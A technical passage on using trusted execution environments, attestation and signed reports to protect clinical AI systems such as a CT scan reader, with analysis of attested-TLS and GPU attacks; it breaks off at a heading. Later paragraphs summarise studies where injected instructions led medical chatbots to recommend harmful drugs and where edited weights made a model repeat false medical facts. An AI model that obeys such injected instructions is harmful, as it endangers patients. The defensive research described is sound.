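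The original SGX solved this with a form of hash tree, which Gueron describes. Each line has a version number that is used in both its encryption and its authentication code. Each group of eight version numbers shares another authentication code, which depends on a counter one level up. Those counters are grouped and authenticated in the same way, and so on up to the top level, which never leaves the processor.

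Suppose a simplified tree has one level of version numbers, the line "no hemorrhage" has version 5, and the counter on the chip is at 41. Storing "hemorrhage" in its place raises the version to 6 and the counter to 42. An attacker then restores the old line, its old code, version 5 and the old code for the version numbers. The line passes its own check because it matches the restored code and version. But the processor checks the version numbers using the current counter value, 42, and their restored code was computed with 41, so this check fails, and the attacker cannot turn the counter back.

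The processor must also make this check before a write. Otherwise, an attacker could replace a neighboring version number with an old one, and the processor might approve the old number by including it when computing the group's new code.

When a check fails, the original SGX discards the data and locks the memory controller, so the machine has to restart. Each code has 56 bits, and Gueron estimates that a forger who restarted the machine after every wrong guess would need about two million years on average to succeed.

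### Why servers gave up the tree

The tree takes up memory and time. In Gueron's standard configuration, 128 megabytes of reserved memory left 96 megabytes for programs. Reading one line could require fetching six lines from memory, although a small cache on the chip usually reduced that number.

This was acceptable while enclaves held keys and passwords. Johnson and colleagues explain that customers then started putting entire applications into enclaves, on servers with several processors. Each extra level of the tree multiplies the memory it can cover by eight, so covering 384 gigabytes would take four more levels. A single read could then require ten fetches, and the tree would occupy about 128 gigabytes.

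Intel removed the tree from its multi-processor servers and used plain encryption with access checks instead. This weakened protection against software attacks as well as physical ones. Two addresses can sometimes lead to the same memory location, so a hostile host could use an unprotected address to change protected data. The tree would have detected the change. Without it, Intel's firmware searches for duplicate addresses at start-up, and the ownership bit catches attempts from outside the protected region.

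Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that the server version of SGX still protects against software that reads, changes or replays memory, but no longer protects integrity or freshness against someone who tampers with the hardware. De Meulemeester and colleagues confirm that TDX, SEV-SNP and the server version of SGX all lack this freshness protection. They exploited the gap with a device whose parts cost $159.

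### Two integrity modes in TDX

TDX uses logical integrity by default, which relies on the ownership bit. The bit records whether the processor's last write to a line used a private key, so it cannot reveal whether someone later changed the contents of the memory chip.

Cryptographic integrity adds an authentication code of fewer than 30 bits to every line of memory. The code covers the encrypted data, the tweak and the ownership bit, so it detects changed bits, a line moved from another address and a line written under another virtual machine's key. It also helps against Rowhammer, a software attack that flips bits in memory by rapidly accessing neighboring cells. The code takes up space that would otherwise be used to correct memory errors, so a hospital or cloud company that uses it gives up some reliability.

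The following table combines Intel's ratings of the two modes with the rating that Johnson and colleagues give the original SGX.

| Protection | Logical integrity | Cryptographic integrity | Original SGX with tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against host software that reads, changes or replays memory | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Against physical reading | Partial | Partial | Yes |
| Against physical changes | No | Partial | Yes |
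| Against physical replay | No | No | Yes |

"Partial" protection against reading means that the data stays secret if the attacker sees the encrypted memory only once, for example after stealing the memory modules. Neither mode detects physical replay, so Cheng and colleagues are wrong to write that the processor can detect any tampering when it loads data from memory. Their claim is also too strong for the default mode more generally.

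Cryptographic integrity still seems worth enabling for a scan reader, mainly to guard against Rowhammer attacks, which do not require anyone to enter the data center. It would not protect a dosing record or a stored result from someone who can install hardware.

### Returning the result, and what the host can still do

The scan reader must send its report through memory shared with the hypervisor, because network cards and disks cannot reach its private pages. Cheng and colleagues note that TDX does not protect the secrecy or integrity of this shared memory. The scan reader must therefore encrypt and authenticate the report before copying it there, and the hospital's gateway must do the same with the images it sends. The encrypted connection must end inside the virtual machine. If it ends at a cloud company server in front of the virtual machine, that server can change the report.

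Isolated execution closes a gap in the Hamburg system for detecting bleeding in the brain, where encryption protected the images only in transit. It does not protect the report after the report reaches the hospital's message router or dictation software.

Several dangers remain even if the processor works exactly as its maker intends:

- **Availability.** Like other TEEs, TDX cannot stop the host from halting the protected software, so the hospital needs a separate alarm for scans that have waited too long.
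- **Input from the host.** Cheng and colleagues list device data, randomness and the machine's notion of time among the things a hostile host may manipulate. A report could carry the wrong time, for instance.
- **Old files.** The hypervisor can present yesterday's copy of an encrypted disk, which decrypts without an error. Disk encryption alone therefore would not protect the GlucOS dosing record against replay.
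- **Bugs in the protected code.** A malformed scan might exploit a flaw in the image software and give an attacker control inside the virtual machine. TDX would then protect the attacker's code from the host as well. It leaves the defense against hijacked program flow to the owner of the virtual machine.

Cheng and colleagues also exclude timing and power analysis from the threat model. Customers have to trust Intel's processor and the TDX module too. Intel publishes the module's source code, but customers have to rely on Intel's assurance that the signed version matches it.

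### The cost in speed

Gueron measured how much the original SGX slowed a program that plays Go. Across ten inputs, the program ran 2.2% to 14% slower, with an average of 5.5%. These figures are a poor guide to the slowdown of a confidential virtual machine in 2026, because the test included SGX's integrity tree, used an early sample of a desktop processor and involved almost no input or output.

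Johnson and colleagues expected that removing the tree would leave only a small delay on each memory access, but gave no percentage. The scan reader would have other delays, such as those from encrypting every image and copying it through shared memory. These depend on the size of the study, so a hospital would have to time its own workload.

The result probably would not decide the matter. Even a 14% slowdown adds only 17 seconds to a two-minute analysis, and a scan can wait much longer than that for a radiologist.

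### What hospitals have used it for

The University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) used SGX in BeeKeeperAI, a project that tests clinical algorithms on data from several health-care organizations. Developers may not want to reveal their algorithms, and hospitals may not want to release patient records. According to Intel's announcement, the platform brings the algorithm and the data together inside an enclave on Microsoft's cloud, while the institution keeps control of its data.

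The platform's stated goals are to protect patient privacy and the developer's intellectual property. Its one integrity measure is a signature check on the algorithm's software image, which helps a hospital confirm that it tested the algorithm the developer submitted. But the platform evaluates algorithms before they reach patients, and the announcement does not describe protecting a result on its way to a clinician.

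Mayo Clinic has a similar purpose but uses a different technology. Halamka and Cerrato's *Secure Computing Enclaves Move Digital Medicine Forward* discusses hardware enclaves, but Mayo chose TripleBlind, a product that computes on encrypted data in software. It lets Mayo test algorithms with outside partners without either side giving up its data or algorithm. The paper is therefore not evidence about hardware TEEs, despite its title. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Healthcare Confidential Computing and the Trusted Execution Environment* (2025) also presents the technology mainly as a way to protect patient data.

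This emphasis on secrecy limits what the deployments can show. If an enclave crashes during a test of an algorithm, the data stays private and the researchers can rerun the test, but if it crashes while a patient with a hemorrhage is waiting, the system has failed at its main task. UCSF's project shows that a health-care organization can adopt SGX but provides little evidence that a TEE keeps clinical output correct and on time.

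### The end of SGX

In October 2026, Intel announced that it would phase out SGX and concentrate on TDX. The last server processors to support SGX will be the Xeon 7 series, code-named Diamond Rapids, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* and LeMagIT's *Processeurs : Intel annonce la fin de son chiffrement historique* (2026). These processors are due in 2027, and Intel will support existing SGX platforms into the early 2030s.

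In *Конец эпохи SGX*, Antipov (2026) attributes the decision largely to the work of adapting programs to enclaves, which is reasonable for a small critical component but burdensome across thousands of virtual servers. Intel had already dropped SGX from its plans for personal computers, while saying its Xeon platforms were "full steam ahead" with the technology.

Intel made that commitment when third-generation Xeon Scalable processors were current, so a manufacturer's stated plans give little assurance for a product that must stay in use for a long time.

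If a hospital installs a Diamond Rapids server in 2028 and expects to use it for ten years, security updates for SGX would end well before 2038, and any flaw found later would go unpatched. The manufacturer of the clinical software could move the software to TDX before updates end, but would have to test it again on the new platform. A manufacturer starting a new product now has little reason to build it around SGX. Insulin pumps are less affected because they use small chips with other forms of isolation, such as Arm's TrustZone.

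Moving to TDX is fairly simple for the scan reader, which already needs a full operating system, but harder for software that relied on a very small enclave. Antipov points out that organizations using SGX to verify particular components will have to rethink their designs. If a developer moved the 25-line dose check into an ordinary confidential virtual machine, a flaw in that machine's operating system could again override the check. A stripped-down operating system would reduce the risk. Alternatively, SEV-SNP divides a virtual machine into four privilege levels, so a developer could run the check at a higher level than the operating system.

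TDX has depended on SGX. In the design that Cheng and colleagues examined, SGX enclaves help produce the attestations that a hospital checks before releasing its keys. Intel will presumably need a replacement for these enclaves in the Xeon generations after Diamond Rapids.

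## Proving which software produced a result

The processor isolates an altered scan reader just as well as an approved one, so the hospital relies on attestation to tell them apart before it releases any keys. Köpsell, Ruzhanskiy and colleagues (2025) describe attestation as verifying only the initial state of the software, so the scan reader also has to sign each report to show that the report came from that software.

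### From files to one measurement

A cryptographic hash turns a file of any size into a short number, 48 bytes long in Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP. Changing one bit of the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same one. As the scan reader starts, each stage hashes the next component before running it and adds the hash to a protected register:

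*R*ᵢ = H(*R*ᵢ₋₁ ∥ H(*c*ᵢ)), with *R*₀ = 0

- *c*ᵢ is the *i*-th component and *R*ᵢ is the register after that component has been added.
- H is the hash function, and ∥ joins two values end to end.

If the components *c*₁, *c*₂ and *c*₃ are the firmware, the operating system and the image-analysis program, the final measurement is *R*₃ = H(H(H(0 ∥ H(*c*₁)) ∥ H(*c*₂)) ∥ H(*c*₃)). Software can add to the register but cannot set it to a chosen value or undo an addition. A malicious operating system is already in the measurement when it starts to run, so nothing it adds later will bring the register back to the approved value.

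The chain covers only what has been hashed. The processor measures the first software placed in the virtual machine, and the developer has to arrange for everything loaded later to be measured. The AI model's weights often stay encrypted on disk until the hospital releases a key, which happens after attestation. In that case, the analysis program has to hash the weights itself when it loads them.

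### The challenge, the signature and the keys

The hospital runs a program called a verifier, which carries out the attestation with the virtual machine in six steps:

1. The verifier sends a random number *n* that it has never used before.
2. The software in the virtual machine creates a private key *s* and a matching public key *p*. It computes *D* = H(*n* ∥ *p*) and asks the TEE to include *D* in its report. The private key stays in protected memory.
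3. The TEE returns the evidence *E* = *R* ∥ *v* ∥ *D* with the signature Sign(*a*, *E*). Here *R* is the measurement, *v* is the version of the chip's security firmware, and *a* is an attestation key that the virtual machine cannot read.
4. The verifier follows the certificate chain. The chip maker's root key signed an intermediate certificate, the intermediate key signed a certificate for this chip's attestation key, and that key signed *E*.
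5. The verifier recomputes *D* from *n* and *p*, and compares *R* and *v* with its list of approved values.
6. If everything matches, the hospital encrypts the keys for the model and the scans under *p* and sends them. Only software that holds *s* can decrypt them.

Evidence recorded last week fails at step 5 because it contains an old *n*. Ordinary software imitating a TEE fails at step 4 because no chip maker certified its key. An altered analysis program passes step 4 but fails the comparison of *R* at step 5.

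The list of approved values is hard to maintain. *Why Nobody Can Verify What Booted Your Server* explains that one register accumulates several components, and that any update changes its value completely. Suppose a cloud company's servers use four firmware versions and three operating system versions, and the hospital accepts two releases of the scan reader. There are 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 legitimate values of *R*, and a routine update adds more. A verifier can instead ask for a log of the individual hashes, recompute *R* from the log, and look up each component separately. This requires only nine entries, but someone must still learn about every update before it reaches the servers. Otherwise, a harmless firmware patch locks the scan reader out of its own keys and delays scans.

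### Signing a scan report

Attestation has tied the public key *p* to the approved program. The program can now use *s* to sign each result:

*M* = H(*W*) ∥ H(*X*) ∥ *Y* ∥ *t* ∥ *c*, with signature Sign(*s*, *M*)

- *W* is the file of model weights and *X* is the scan, including the patient identifier stored with it.
- *Y* is the report.
- *t* is the time, and *c* is a counter that goes up by one with each report.

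Suppose the hospital's gateway hashes a head CT at 9:04, stores the hash, a94b (hashes here are shortened to four characters), and sends the scan. The program, which has loaded a model with the hash 7c1e, signs the message "7c1e, a94b, hemorrhage in the left frontal lobe, 9:06, 1842." The hospital's reporting software verifies the signature under *p*, checks that 7c1e is on its list of approved models, and compares a94b with the gateway's value for that patient. It also requires the time to be within ten minutes of the hospital's clock and the counter to be above 1841.

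| What someone changes | What happens |
|---|---|
| The analysis program, before start-up | *R* does not match, so the hospital withholds the keys and no report exists |
| The model weights, before the program loads them | The program signs a different hash, and the model check fails |
| "Hemorrhage" to "no hemorrhage," after signing | The signature check fails |
| 9:06 to 11:06, after signing | The signature check fails |
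| The virtual machine's clock to 11:06, before signing | The signature is valid, but the time check fails |
| Nothing, but they resend yesterday's report on the same scan | The time and counter checks fail |
| Nothing, but they attach another patient's report | The scan check fails |
| The scan, before the gateway hashes it | Every check passes |

The counter also shows when a report is missing. If report 1844 follows 1842, then 1843 was lost or withheld. A counter stored on disk would be vulnerable to the same old-copy attack as the GlucOS dosing record. The program can avoid this by creating a new key each time it starts, getting a new attestation for that key, and counting from 1 again.

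A signature protects the report only as far as the last program that verifies it. An encrypted connection ends at the hospital's gateway, but the signature can stay with the report through the message router and into the reporting software. The dictation macro then copies the finding into the radiologist's text, which the signature does not cover. To check the copied finding, the reporting software would have to keep the signed original and compare the two when the radiologist signs off.

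### A phone that signs pain scores

Bilous, Ostapchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Tele-Rehabilitation via Edge AI-Oracle Architecture for Spatiotemporal Pain Assessment*, designed a system of this kind for people doing rehabilitation exercises at home. A phone films the patient's face, and a small neural network turns the expression into a pain score that can trigger an insurance payment. They assume the attacker is the patient, who might overstate pain to get more money or controlled painkillers and may have full control of the phone's operating system.

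The design uses Arm's TrustZone, which splits a phone's processor into a normal and a secure part. On the normal side, standard software finds 478 points on the face and reduces them to 42 distances per frame. The secure side checks the hash of the network's weights and runs the network on 120 frames (about five seconds of video). It then signs the score together with the patient's account number, the time, a counter and the identifier of a session log. The identifier is a hash of the log, which contains the 42 distances for every frame and the hash of the weights, so the signature indirectly covers the model and its input.

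A program on a blockchain receives the signed score, verifies the signature, and rejects any counter value that has not increased. It then waits 24 hours before making the record final. During that time, an auditor run by the medical institution can run a reference copy of the model on the logged distances and dispute the score if the two results differ by more than a set threshold.

The computation appears to fit within the available memory and time. The network has about 60,000 parameters and occupies 0.34 megabytes, well within the 16 to 64 megabytes of a typical TrustZone partition. One run took 0.45 milliseconds with 8-bit arithmetic, and signing took 0.71. Switching between the two sides adds up to 2 milliseconds, a figure Bilous and colleagues took from earlier literature, which brings the total to about 3 of the 33 milliseconds available per frame. But they measured the run and signing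 times on a single core of an Apple M4 computer, without TrustZone and with signing in ordinary software, so the protected version remains untested. They note that a phone's secure hardware signs roughly ten times more slowly.

A valid signature on a pain score proves only which network produced it, and this network's scores are poor. On real video of 87 volunteers exposed to painful heat, the network had an average F1 score of 0.519, where 1 is perfect. F1 accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. Half of these clips showed pain, so a program that always answered "pain" would have scored 0.667. On synthetic video, the network scored 0.683.

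Bilous and colleagues also simulated tampering, with 500 honest submissions for comparison. Even for honest submissions, the phone's 8-bit network and the auditor's full-precision one differed by up to 0.131 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the threshold must be about 0.15 to avoid accusing honest patients. At that threshold, the auditor catches every inflation above it but none below. Giving the auditor the same 8-bit network should remove most of this disagreement, because integer arithmetic can be made to give identical answers on both machines.

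It would not close a larger gap in the design, which lets an attacker who controls the phone's operating system get a false pain index signed. According to the paper, such an attacker cannot fabricate a valid index because the signing key never leaves the secure side, but that only prevents changing a score after the network has produced it. The 42 distances come from the normal side, where the attacker can replace them with distances taken from a video of someone in agony. The secure side will compute a high score from them and sign it, and the auditor will get the same score when rerunning the model on the same false distances.

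### Connections that reach the wrong machine

Attestation usually travels over TLS, the protocol that encrypts web connections. Normally a TLS server proves its identity with a certificate for its name. In attested TLS, the server sends attestation evidence with the certificate or in place of it, so that the client learns which software it has reached.

SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (July 2026) reported that an attacker can divert such connections to a compromised machine. The news brief is based on older work that covers two separate attacks, which the brief conflates.

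The diversion attack works because a measurement identifies software but not the computer running it. Suppose an attacker has extracted the attestation key from one TEE, anywhere in the world. A hostile cloud administrator redirects the hospital's connection to that machine. The attacker uses the stolen key to sign evidence that lists the approved scan reader, and the certificate chain is valid because the chip is genuine. The hospital then sends its scans and keys to the attacker. Sardar (2025) described these steps for an internet standards group in March 2025. *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) reports the weakness in Intel's RA-TLS and in a proposed internet standard, because neither verifies the server's identity.

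The condition is hard to meet but realistic. De Meulemeester and colleagues used physical access to forge Intel TDX attestation reports, and XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes a malicious hypervisor forging AMD SEV-SNP reports. Diversion is serious because one compromised chip can impersonate every uncompromised one.

In a relay attack, the attacker sits between the hospital and the real scan reader, passes the hospital's challenge to the reader, and returns the reader's genuine evidence. The hospital accepts the evidence and then encrypts its data to the attacker. Whether this works depends on how the contents of the field *D* bind the evidence to the connection.

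In *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026) tested seven candidates for *D*, all for attestation during the handshake, the opening exchange in which the two sides agree on keys. They modeled each candidate in ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks. They checked whether a client and server that both complete a session with the same evidence also share the same secret. They did this for three secrets: the first shared secret, the key that encrypts the rest of the handshake, and the key that encrypts the application data, which is the only one that protects the scans.

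None of the seven reached that level. If *D* contains only the client's random number, the attacker forwards the number to the real server. If *D* also contains the server's public key, as in the six steps above, the attacker also needs the matching private key. Adding a value called the early exporter does not help enough, because both sides compute it from the client's opening message, before the server has proved anything.

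A mathematical model can miss flaws in real code, but an attack that it finds in the design applies to every faithful implementation. Four had used two of the tested methods, and the September 2026 draft *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, by Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026), adds a fifth and describes what became of them:

| Implementation | What tied the evidence to the connection | Status in September 2026 |
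|---|---|---|
| Meta's AI, used for WhatsApp's Private Processing | Client's random number | Still vulnerable; a revised specification adds the server's public key |
| Edgeless Systems Contrast | Random number and server's public key | Still vulnerable |
| Cocos AI, up to version 0.8.2 | Random number and server's public key | Redesigned; two further critical advisories in August |
| Confidential Computing Consortium's proof of concept | Random number and server's public key | Archived in July |
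| Privasys | Evidence not bound to the session | Moved to attestation after the handshake |

Sardar reports in *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* that the security firm Trail of Bits had reviewed Meta's system extensively without finding the relay attacks.

CVE-2026-33697, an entry in the public catalog of software flaws, is narrower than the news coverage suggests. According to the National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2026-33697 Detail*, it covers the relay attack on Cocos AI versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2, which requires the attacker to first extract the server's temporary TLS key through physical access, a side channel or a similar attack. OSV's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026) rates its severity 7.5 out of 10, with high attack complexity. Sardar and colleagues compare this score with the 5.3 given to a well-known attack on AMD's memory protection and call attested TLS one of the weakest links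 in confidential computing. The comparison is shaky because different organizations set the scores and some physical attacks have no score. One of the August advisories on Cocos AI supports their view better. It reports that the verifier could accept AMD evidence with *D* left empty, which an attacker can exploit without a stolen key.

Van Lare (2026), in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, argues that products bind attestation to a connection incorrectly and that the hardware root of trust is intact. Van Lare works for a company that sells an alternative, but the argument is correct for relay attacks. It does not apply to diversion, which starts from a TEE that has already failed.

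### Repairs for relay and for diversion

To prevent relaying, Sardar and colleagues recommend attesting after the handshake, when both ends can compute a value *e* from the connection's secrets. The server then sets *D* = H(*n* ∥ *p* ∥ *e*). An attacker in the middle has one connection to the hospital and another to the real scan reader, and the two have different values of *e*. The real scan reader's evidence contains the value from its own connection, which doesn't match the hospital's, so relaying it fails even if the attacker has the server's TLS key. Formal analysis of the proposal is still under way.

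Oina and Miladinovic report in *Beyond the Identity Crisis* that Cocos AI's developers chose a smaller change, binding the evidence to the handshake key, the middle of the three levels. Sardar and colleagues consider that level insufficient because the handshake key does not protect the data the client sends afterward. *FACTS-TLS (2026)* proposes keeping attestation inside the handshake with extra keys and challenges, but the September draft lists it as vulnerable too. Another proposal, TLSLatch, adds attestation of the current session without changing existing applications or certificates. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines (2026)* describes a test of it on server hardware from the Chinese company Hygon.

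None of this stops diversion by itself, since an attacker with a stolen attestation key can sign any *e*. The hospital also has to establish whose machine it has reached. *TEE Anchor (2026)* proposes evidence of which organization owns a machine, which would exclude a compromised chip in the attacker's own building. More simply, a hospital that rents a few fixed servers could accept only the chip identifiers listed in its contract. This becomes awkward if the cloud company moves virtual machines between servers, and the hospital would still need a trustworthy way to obtain the list.

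### The right software with the wrong answer

If the connection reaches the right machine and every check passes, the hospital knows which program and model processed which input. It does not know whether the input was accurate or the model is any good. It also cannot be certain what the program is doing now, because an attacker who exploits a bug after start-up can use the signing key without changing the measurement.

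Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) showed in *CT-GAN* that an attacker can alter a scan before the model runs. They trained neural networks to add lung cancer to CT scans or remove it, and showed in an authorized penetration test that they could intercept and manipulate scans inside a working hospital's network. Three radiologists, unaware of the tampering, diagnosed cancer in 99% of the scans with an added tumor and missed it in 94% of those with a tumor removed. Once they knew about the attack, the figures were still 60% and 87%. The altered scans also fooled an AI screening tool every time.

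Measuring the model would not detect a scan altered before analysis, because the model is unchanged. The signed report would simply contain the hash of the altered scan. If the scanner signed each scan, the scan reader or the gateway could detect the change by verifying the signature before analysis. This check relies on trusting the scanner, and an attacker who controls the scanner's software can alter the image before signing.

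Measurement is best suited to detecting edited weights. In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024) changed 1.1% of a language model's weights to make it repeat false medical facts. They tested 1,025 such facts, and the edited models performed as well as before on other biomedical tasks. An ordinary accuracy test would probably miss the change, but a hash of the weights would reveal it even if the attacker had altered only one weight.

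If someone edits the model file after the hospital or manufacturer has approved it, the hash check fails when the program loads the model, before the first patient gets an answer. If the edit came before approval, for instance in a model downloaded from a public site, the approved hash is the hash of the edited model and every later check passes. The check also misses edits made in memory after loading, unless the program hashes the weights again. The TEE's isolation has to prevent those edits, and if the model runs on a GPU, the GPU needs attestation too.

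In a prompt injection attack, the attacker hides instructions in text that a language model reads. Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, ran 216 simulated conversations between patients and commercial chatbots, half of them with injected instructions. The chatbots gave the harmful recommendation in 102 of the 108 attacked conversations (94.4%). In the most dangerous scenarios, which included recommending thalidomide and other drugs known to harm a fetus, the attack succeeded in 33 of 36 conversations. Most of the 216 conversations used small models since replaced by newer ones, so the rates may be lower today. In a smaller test on the leading models of 2025, the attack still succeeded in 14 of 15 conversations.

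Measuring the model, at start-up or later, does not catch these attacks, because the model and the program are the approved ones and the malicious instruction is in the input. Measurement helps only if the attacker puts the instruction in a fixed settings file that the program hashes at start-up. For the other attacks, the signed record can help an investigator afterwards. If the hospital has stored the full text sent to the model, the input hash proves that the stored copy is what the model read, and the investigator can find the malicious instruction in it.

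## Protecting and checking computation on GPUs

Imaging models often do their arithmetic on a GPU, a separate chip with thousands of small processing units and its own memory. An attacker who can write to that memory can change the model's weights after the program on the main processor has hashed them. The signed report would still contain the approved hash.

A confidential virtual machine does not by itself protect the data it sends to a GPU. It can encrypt whatever it sends to a network card or a disk, which only carries or stores the data. But *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) points out that a GPU has to compute on readable data. On an ordinary server, the host's administrators can read and write the GPU's memory and control registers over PCIe, the connection between processor and GPU. Someone with hardware on that connection can also read or change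 data as it crosses.

### Two ways to include the GPU

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes two designs for bringing an accelerator, such as a GPU, inside the protected boundary.

In the native design, the accelerator has its own TEE. It isolates and attests its computation, accepts and returns encrypted data, and turns off debugging features and performance counters during the computation. In some of these systems, only the accelerator can decrypt the input, so the host's software passes along data it cannot read. Others also use a TEE on the processor, which decrypts the input, prepares it and encrypts it again for the accelerator. The scan reader needs the processor's TEE too, because its software has to unpack and preprocess the images before the model can use them.

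In the bridged design, the accelerator has no protected mode, or the system does not use it. The processor's TEE treats the accelerator as an extension of itself, and the hardware or hypervisor blocks all other software from reaching it. Data travels to the accelerator unencrypted. Pattern Labs and Anthropic acknowledge that the approach is "not airtight." They are mainly concerned with secrecy, but an unencrypted connection also threatens integrity, since a device on it could change "hemorrhage" to "no hemorrhage" on the way back. A filter can reduce the risk. *WADJET* (El-Hadedy, 2026) describes ccAI, which puts an FPGA between the host and an unmodified accelerator to check every packet on behalf of a confidential virtual machine.

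### One scan through an NVIDIA GPU

NVIDIA's confidential mode, introduced with the H100, follows the native design with a TEE on each side. NVIDIA has published few details, so Gu and colleagues reconstructed how it works by intercepting the driver's communication with the chip and comparing it with patents and open-source code. A head CT would pass through these steps:

1. **Start-up.** Small security processors on the GPU carry out a secure boot of its firmware, which NVIDIA has signed.
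2. **Keys.** The GPU driver, which runs inside the confidential virtual machine, agrees on a shared secret with the GPU through SPDM, a protocol for authenticating devices. The two sides derive 44 session keys from it, with separate keys for different parts of the GPU and for each direction of transfer.
3. **Firewall.** The GPU blocks the host from a protected region of its memory and from most control registers. When Gu and colleagues probed every register position, 7.94% returned a value in normal mode and 0.02% in confidential mode. That still leaves 1,042 positions, most with no public documentation.
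4. **GPU attestation.** A verifier in the virtual machine requests a signed report of the GPU's firmware and configuration. The signing key comes from a secret fused into the chip. The verifier follows the certificates to its own copy of NVIDIA's root certificate, so that a compromised driver can't supply a false one. It also checks for revoked certificates and compares the measurements with NVIDIA's approved values.
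5. **Transfer in.** The virtual machine encrypts the CT, adds an authentication code and places the result in shared memory. A copy engine on the GPU fetches it, checks the code and decrypts the CT into the protected region.
6. **Computation.** The model runs on readable data, and the processing units can use only the protected region.
7. **Return.** The copy engine encrypts the result with a different key. The virtual machine checks and decrypts it, and then signs the report.

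The encryption in steps 5 and 7 includes a counter that goes up with each message, so if someone replays an old encrypted CT, it fails the authentication check. Encrypted server memory lacks this protection against replay. The evidence for these two steps is partly indirect. Gu and colleagues saw NVIDIA's software fetch the relevant keys, but the part that moves a user's data is closed-source, and they describe their account of it as reasoned speculation.

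Gu and colleagues also found that the host can read some of the information that accompanies commands to the GPU, such as the markers for the next command to read or write. By changing these markers, the host might repeat, reorder or omit commands, though it can't forge them. They call this a possible partial loss of integrity and do not report using it to alter a model's output. They shared their findings with NVIDIA.

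The H100 does not encrypt its memory, according to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025). That memory sits inside the chip package, and NVIDIA's threat model excludes attackers who open the package to probe it. The next generation, Blackwell, encrypts its memory. It also encrypts NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs, which matters for models too large for one chip.

### Where trust still rests on the processor

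NVIDIA's confidential mode works only with a processor that supports confidential virtual machines, and *C8s* (2026) calls the processor "the attestation trust anchor." The virtual machine holds the readable scan, the model and the session keys, and has full rights to configure the GPU. An attacker who takes over the virtual machine can therefore load different weights onto the GPU through the usual encrypted channel. The GPU's attestation would remain valid because it covers the GPU's firmware and configuration, not the model.

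The hospital first checks the processor's attestation and then relies on the attested software to check the GPU. If an attacker can forge the processor's attestation with a stolen key, a genuine GPU report no longer proves that the GPU is attached to the approved scan reader. *C8s* combines both sets of evidence in one report for an outside service to check. The hospital can then see the GPU's evidence directly, but the combined report still depends on the processor.

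Confidential mode does not guarantee availability either. The host can disconnect the GPU at any time.

### The cost of confidential mode

Two recent studies measured the slowdown on language models. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) used a single rented H100. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) used a server with eight B200s.

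| GPU and software | Model | Cost of confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| One H100 | Mistral-7B | First word takes 21.8% longer; total output falls 15.0% |
| One H100 | Qwen3-30B-A3B | First word takes 27.8% longer; total output falls 17.5% |
| One B200, standard software | Qwen3-8B | Output falls 34% to 39% |
| One B200, patched software | Qwen2.5-72B | Output usually falls about 1%, at worst 6.5% |
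| Eight B200s, patched software | MiniMax-M2.7 | Output falls about 3%, or up to 14% for short answers |

Wang and colleagues report larger throughput gaps for the H100 than the table shows, 17.7% and 21.1%, because they divide the difference by throughput in confidential mode. The table's percentages are relative to throughput in normal mode.

Software accounts for most of the difference between the B200 results. In normal mode, the program copies each finished token (a word or part of one) back to the processor while the GPU works on the next. Confidential mode made the standard software wait for the copy to finish, and the patch removes most of this wait. Each command to the GPU also takes about 12 microseconds longer because the command channel is encrypted. In a synthetic test, Asad and Grunseid found that this delay made each step take 2.41 times as long when the program sent commands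 one by one, but only 1.04 times as long when it recorded them and sent them together. Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, which presumably benefits from low overhead figures, but they also report the high ones and explain how they arise.

Neither study tested an imaging model. As a rough estimate, suppose a CT scan is 500 megabytes and analyzing it requires 1,000 separate commands. At 3.5 gigabytes per second, the lowest rate that Asad and Grunseid report for large encrypted transfers, the transfer takes 0.14 seconds instead of 0.01, and the commands add 0.012 seconds. Like the processor's own slowdown, this delay is negligible for a scan.

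A language model that advises many clinicians at once is more of a concern. On the H100, the larger model reached its maximum throughput at about 32 simultaneous requests in confidential mode, compared with about 40 in normal mode. A hospital that tests its system only at quiet times might miss this limit. Wang and colleagues suggest starting with 15% to 25% extra capacity.

### Freivalds' test

If a hospital's GPU has no confidential mode, or the hospital does not want to rely on a closed design, the processor's TEE can send the heavy arithmetic to an untrusted GPU and check the results. This is worthwhile only if checking a result takes much less computation than producing it, as is the case for matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the work in a neural network.

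Suppose the GPU claims that *C* is the product of two *n* × *n* matrices *A* and *B*. Rusins Freivalds's 1977 test picks a random vector *s*, with each entry drawn from a set *S* of numbers, and accepts the claim if:

*Cs* = *A*(*Bs*)

This takes 3*n*² multiplications, while computing *AB* the ordinary way takes *n*³. For *n* = 1,000, that is 3 million instead of 1 billion.

The test always accepts a correct product and accepts a wrong one with probability at most 1/|*S*|, where |*S*| is the number of values in *S*. If *C* is wrong, the error *D* = *C* − *AB* has a nonzero entry in some row. For any choice of the other entries of *s*, at most one value of the entry of *s* that multiplies it makes that row of *Ds* zero, and the test accepts only if every row of *Ds* is zero. Repeating the test *k* times with independent vectors lowers the bound to 1/|*S*|<sup>*k*</sup>.

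For a small example, let *A* have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let *B* have the rows (2, 0) and (1, 3). The correct product has the rows (4, 6) and (10, 12), but the GPU returns (4, 6) and (10, 13). The TEE draws *s* = (5, 2) from the digits 0 to 9:

- *Bs* = (10, 11), so *A*(*Bs*) = (32, 74).
- *Cs* = (32, 76).

The second entries differ, so the TEE rejects the answer. This error would have passed only if the second entry of *s* had been 0, a 1 in 10 chance.

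### How Slalom checks a single scan

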